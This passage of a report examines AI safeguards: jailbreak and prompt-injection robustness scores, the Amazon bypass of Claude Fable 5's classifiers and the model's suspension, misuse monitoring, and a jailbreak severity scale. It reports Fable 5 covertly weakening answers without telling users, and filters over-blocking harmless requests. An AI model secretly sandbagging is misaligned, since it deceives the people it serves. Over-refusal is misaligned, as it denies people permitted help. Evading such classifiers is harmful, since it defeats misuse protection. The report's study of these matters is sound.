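The card also reports how well the model resisted OpenAI's own jailbreaks, which adapt over a conversation, without the safeguards that surround it in use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the more capable model, resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive", but they don't suggest that greater ability made the model itself harder to jailbreak. For public use, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, much like Anthropic's probes, and can stop an answer midway. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially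 harmful activity as those of earlier models.

Resistance to known prompt injections improved much more. On attacks planted in search results and in the output of software tools, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 0.946, so the largest model was not the most robust on this test. The attacks were known in advance, and the ranking might differ against an attacker who adapts.

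OpenAI also used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years of work for one Nvidia A100 processor. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour, the search would have cost over $700,000. That is more than 3,000 times the cost of the UK institute's automated attack on the filter for GPT-5's prompts, excluding the institute's research costs, though the two searches had different targets. OpenAI plans to keep its search running for as long as the model is in use.

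## How much protection comes from outside the classifier, and what it costs users

A company that runs a classifier can also look for patterns across a customer's requests, close accounts, retrain the classifier after someone reports a way around it, and give vetted professionals a less restricted model. Most of the public evidence about these measures comes from the companies that use them. The most detailed case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew for almost three weeks in June 2026 after researchers reported a single bypass.

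### What each measure denies an attacker

Batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests, makes it harder for attackers to learn from blocked ones. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers improved by finding out which texts they blocked, so it had to trigger many blocks. Hundreds of thousands of related blocked requests stand out, even though each looks ordinary by itself. The institute recommends looking for such patterns because its program is a general search procedure that an attacker could run again on an improved classifier.

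Account bans make this kind of search harder, because the attacker has to keep replacing closed accounts. That would stop most people, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to copy its models' abilities. Bans work against such an operation only if the company can tell that the accounts belong together.

Finding such connections requires records. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5, including businesses, to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. An attacker who spread the work over several months might still avoid detection, because the early records would be gone before the attack was finished.

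Rapid retraining shortens how long a jailbreak works, provided the company hears about it. Anthropic pays people who report universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login details.

Verified access lets a company filter the public strictly while still giving professionals the blocked answers they need. For its earlier classifiers, Anthropic vetted exempt users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. An attacker can't pass that check by claiming in a prompt to be a biologist, and would have to impersonate an approved organisation or steal its credentials.

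A narrow list of forbidden subjects makes it harder for attackers to pass off their requests as ordinary use, but the list has to include everything dangerous that the model can do. Anthropic had long blocked only a small selection of questions about biological weapons, and when it launched Fable 5 it was "no longer certain" that this was enough. It was worried about well-funded attackers, and its models had become better at real laboratory problems.

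In one test, the model behind Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the way a gene therapy virus's outer shell assembles. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter that blocks its use will also block medical research.

### Evidence from live products

The most recent evidence on monitoring comes from Anthropic staff. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each answer, to assess the safety of the conversation so far. Claude notes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

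On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower them. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the conversations flagged at the 78% and 1% rates would be harmful. That many false alarms would be unacceptable in a filter that refused requests, but self-assessment only marks conversations for later review, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. A false alarm therefore takes some of a reviewer's time, and the user doesn't notice it.

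Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that monitoring helps, and that the other methods had been missing a good deal of misuse. But a user who has persuaded Claude that a harmful project is legitimate may have influenced its assessment too. Anthropic accepts that the system can miss people who deliberately evade it.

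Anthropic reports that it closed the accounts, updated its detectors and informed the authorities in every case of criminal use it investigated. Mediafax's *Inteligenţa artificială devine o unealtă majoră pentru infracţiuni, avertizează Anthropic*, a Romanian news report, describes a group that used Claude to obtain data from at least 17 organisations in one month, including medical institutions and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of more than $500,000.

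Late in 2025 Anthropic disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. In both cases Anthropic banned the attackers after they had started work, and in the first case they had already done serious damage. The reports can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, since nobody can count the campaigns it never noticed.

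### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to a small group of cyber defenders and software companies because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9 it released a successor in two versions, Mythos 5 for the same kind of vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. A company spokesperson quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* said that the two differed only in what the safeguards allowed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy its abilities, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

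In Anthropic's tests before the launch, more than 1,000 hours of attacks in an outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful cyber requests that one outside partner sent, alone and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

The UK AI Security Institute got further. Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on launch day that within a few hours the team had a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a hacking task, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

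The report that alarmed the US government came from Amazon, whose researchers also had access. They got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. SiliconANGLE cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined.

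On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, notes that a US official confirmed the order.

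The government was concerned that someone could get past the safeguards that kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous for general release. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," said the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Others quoted there suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

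In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks of this kind, so recalling models over them would halt nearly all new releases. In an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison, security expert Katie Moussouris went further and called the reported behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

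Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account than the June 12 statement, which had not mentioned the exploit code. Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. This is strong evidence against the claim that the bypass had released Mythos's special abilities.

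It is a weaker reply to the claim that the filter had failed. After the return, Anthropic published rules that classify exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The bypass therefore seems to have gone beyond the harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, though an attacker could easily have got the result elsewhere.

Anthropic then trained a classifier to catch the reported technique. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure was the headline claim in press coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), but it applies to one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop someone who changed the technique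 to evade it.

According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Patching one technique took less than three weeks, but for most of that time the only protection was that nobody could use the model.

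### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about the danger of a single finding without any common way to rate it. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

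- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. Unreliable output lowers this score, because the attacker then needs the expertise to sort good answers from bad.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
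- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if a fix will take a long time, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique is.

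Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the bypass would presumably also score 0, because much weaker models could do the same thing. The scale therefore supports Anthropic's side of the dispute, if its tests of the other models are accepted. Someone other than Anthropic would need to run those tests for the rating to persuade a government.

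Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge the extra harm it causes. But the rating of an unchanged failure then falls as other companies release more capable or less protected models. The score is a poor measure of how well the filter works, because a filter could fail often on tasks that weaker models can do and still have no findings rated above CJS-0.

A jailbreak with a low rating may also become more serious later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers used an automated system to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A universal technique that took months of specialist work would score 0 for discoverability until somebody published it. Assessors might account for such cases by using their power to raise a level, but only if they foresee them.

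Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the Amazon bypass as minor at most, but calls the scale an attempt by Anthropic to write rules for its competitors. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

### What users paid

Fable 5's users paid mainly in harmless requests that the filters sent to a weaker model. Anthropic has changed the filters several times since the launch:

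| Date (2026) | Change | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with most biology and chemistry questions sent to Opus 4.8 | Filters triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | New classifier for the technique in the Amazon report | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Rewritten rules for biology | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
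| September 1 | Fable 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

The launch figure, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives as an average, is a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final system. The gap is smaller per exchange, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a session has 20 exchanges and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the filter, about 5% of sessions will trigger it at least once. On those assumptions, the filters fired about five times as often per exchange as the research system, which covered far fewer subjects.

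The average also hides how unevenly the filters affected users, since many people never triggered them while a biologist did so constantly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model the day after the launch, though it soon got a normal answer. The article describes Fable 5's filters as "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, calling them "a little too trigger-happy".

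When Fable 5 detected advanced AI development, it at first gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

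The invisible limits affected far less traffic than the other filters but caused some of the angriest complaints. Without a notice that a filter has acted, users don't know to rephrase the question, use another product or report a mistake, and outsiders can't estimate the filter's false-positive rate.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defended the strict filters, although he found some of the biology blocks comically broad. He argued that Anthropic would not have released Mythos without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to using the weaker model 5% of the time was using it all the time. That is a good argument for people who rarely trigger the filters, but it is less convincing for a biologist, who would have got the weaker model either way and also had to accept data retention to use the stronger one.

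An answer from Opus is better for the user than a refusal, but worse than one from Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says its safeguards probably reduced Fable's score on some tests, because Opus completed the tasks on which they intervened. Five percentage points is a noticeable loss on ordinary technical work, though chance may explain part of it.

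According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company made the August reduction by rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asking experts to comment, and retraining the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so the public version remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

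Part of the 60% reduction in September came from a policy change that allowed requests the earlier filters had blocked on purpose, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June, but it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them.

Verified access shifts some of the burden onto professionals, who must apply and wait. When Fable 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has also softened its data policy. It is developing a system that lets businesses keep the stored data on their own cloud servers, and until that is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. This addresses a real complaint, but it presumably leaves Anthropic with less data to search for slow attacks by those customers.

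### Did over-blocking buy the robustness?

Anthropic says that part of the protection comes from deliberately setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then reaches only requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

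In an invented example of how the margin works, a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2 blocks 2.3% of harmless requests and 84% of harmful ones. If disguising the harmful requests lowers their average score to 2, the filter blocks only half of them. Lowering the threshold to 1 would bring that back to 84%, but it would also block 15.9% of harmless requests, seven times as many as before, because the classifier would be no better at telling the two kinds apart.

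It is much harder to say how much of Fable 5's resistance came from its margin. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models. But the test can't isolate the margin's effect, because Fable 5 had new classifiers as well as a wider margin, and one of the earlier models, Opus 4.6, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests.

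FAR.AI's leaderboard, on which none of 1,500 attacks was universal against Fable 5, has the same limitation. FAR.AI ran the tests in mid-July, when the margin was widest, before Anthropic narrowed the biology filters and released Fable 5.1.

Some evidence suggests that a filter can work without a wide margin. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused very little ordinary traffic and was still hard to evade, but it protected only a few weapons subjects that ordinary users seldom raise. Cybersecurity is different because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws with the same tools. When the protected subject overlaps this much with everyday work, a filter probably has to block more harmless requests to be equally hard to evade.

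Fable 5.1 is a partial test because it has a narrower margin. Anthropic had two outside organisations attack its cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Neither these tests nor Anthropic's own produced evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is encouraging, but "critical" is the top level of Anthropic's draft scale, so the result doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

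For biology, Anthropic checked that the narrower classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not say in the update what share of harmful requests each version misses. A stronger test would have the same red-teamers attack both versions for the same number of hours.

### Subjects without this protection

Anthropic excludes several kinds of misuse from Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, including fraud and scams that don't involve malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and other financial crime, cheating in games, and automated web scraping. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't regard all of them as harmful. But it has published nothing showing that the separate classifiers were tested comparably or have a comparable margin.

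Criminals do use chatbots for fraud. The threat report that Mediafax covered also describes people using Claude to write emotionally persuasive messages for romance scams on Telegram, with victims in the United States, Japan and Korea, and to help North Korean workers get jobs by deception. A filter as strict as Fable 5's would be hard to apply here because a fraudulent love letter can be identical to a sincere one. Evidence of fraud is more likely to appear in an account's activity, such as one user writing to dozens of supposed partners, so monitoring and bans probably provide most of the protection against these schemes.

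Conversations about suicide and self-harm are another exception, because blocking the subject would turn away people who need help. Anthropic found that Fable 5's underlying model had become worse in some respects at handling these conversations and could improve in some areas of child safety. It dealt with these problems largely by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own chat service gives the model, and plans to address them when training future models. Other companies that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so the change doesn't automatically protect their users.
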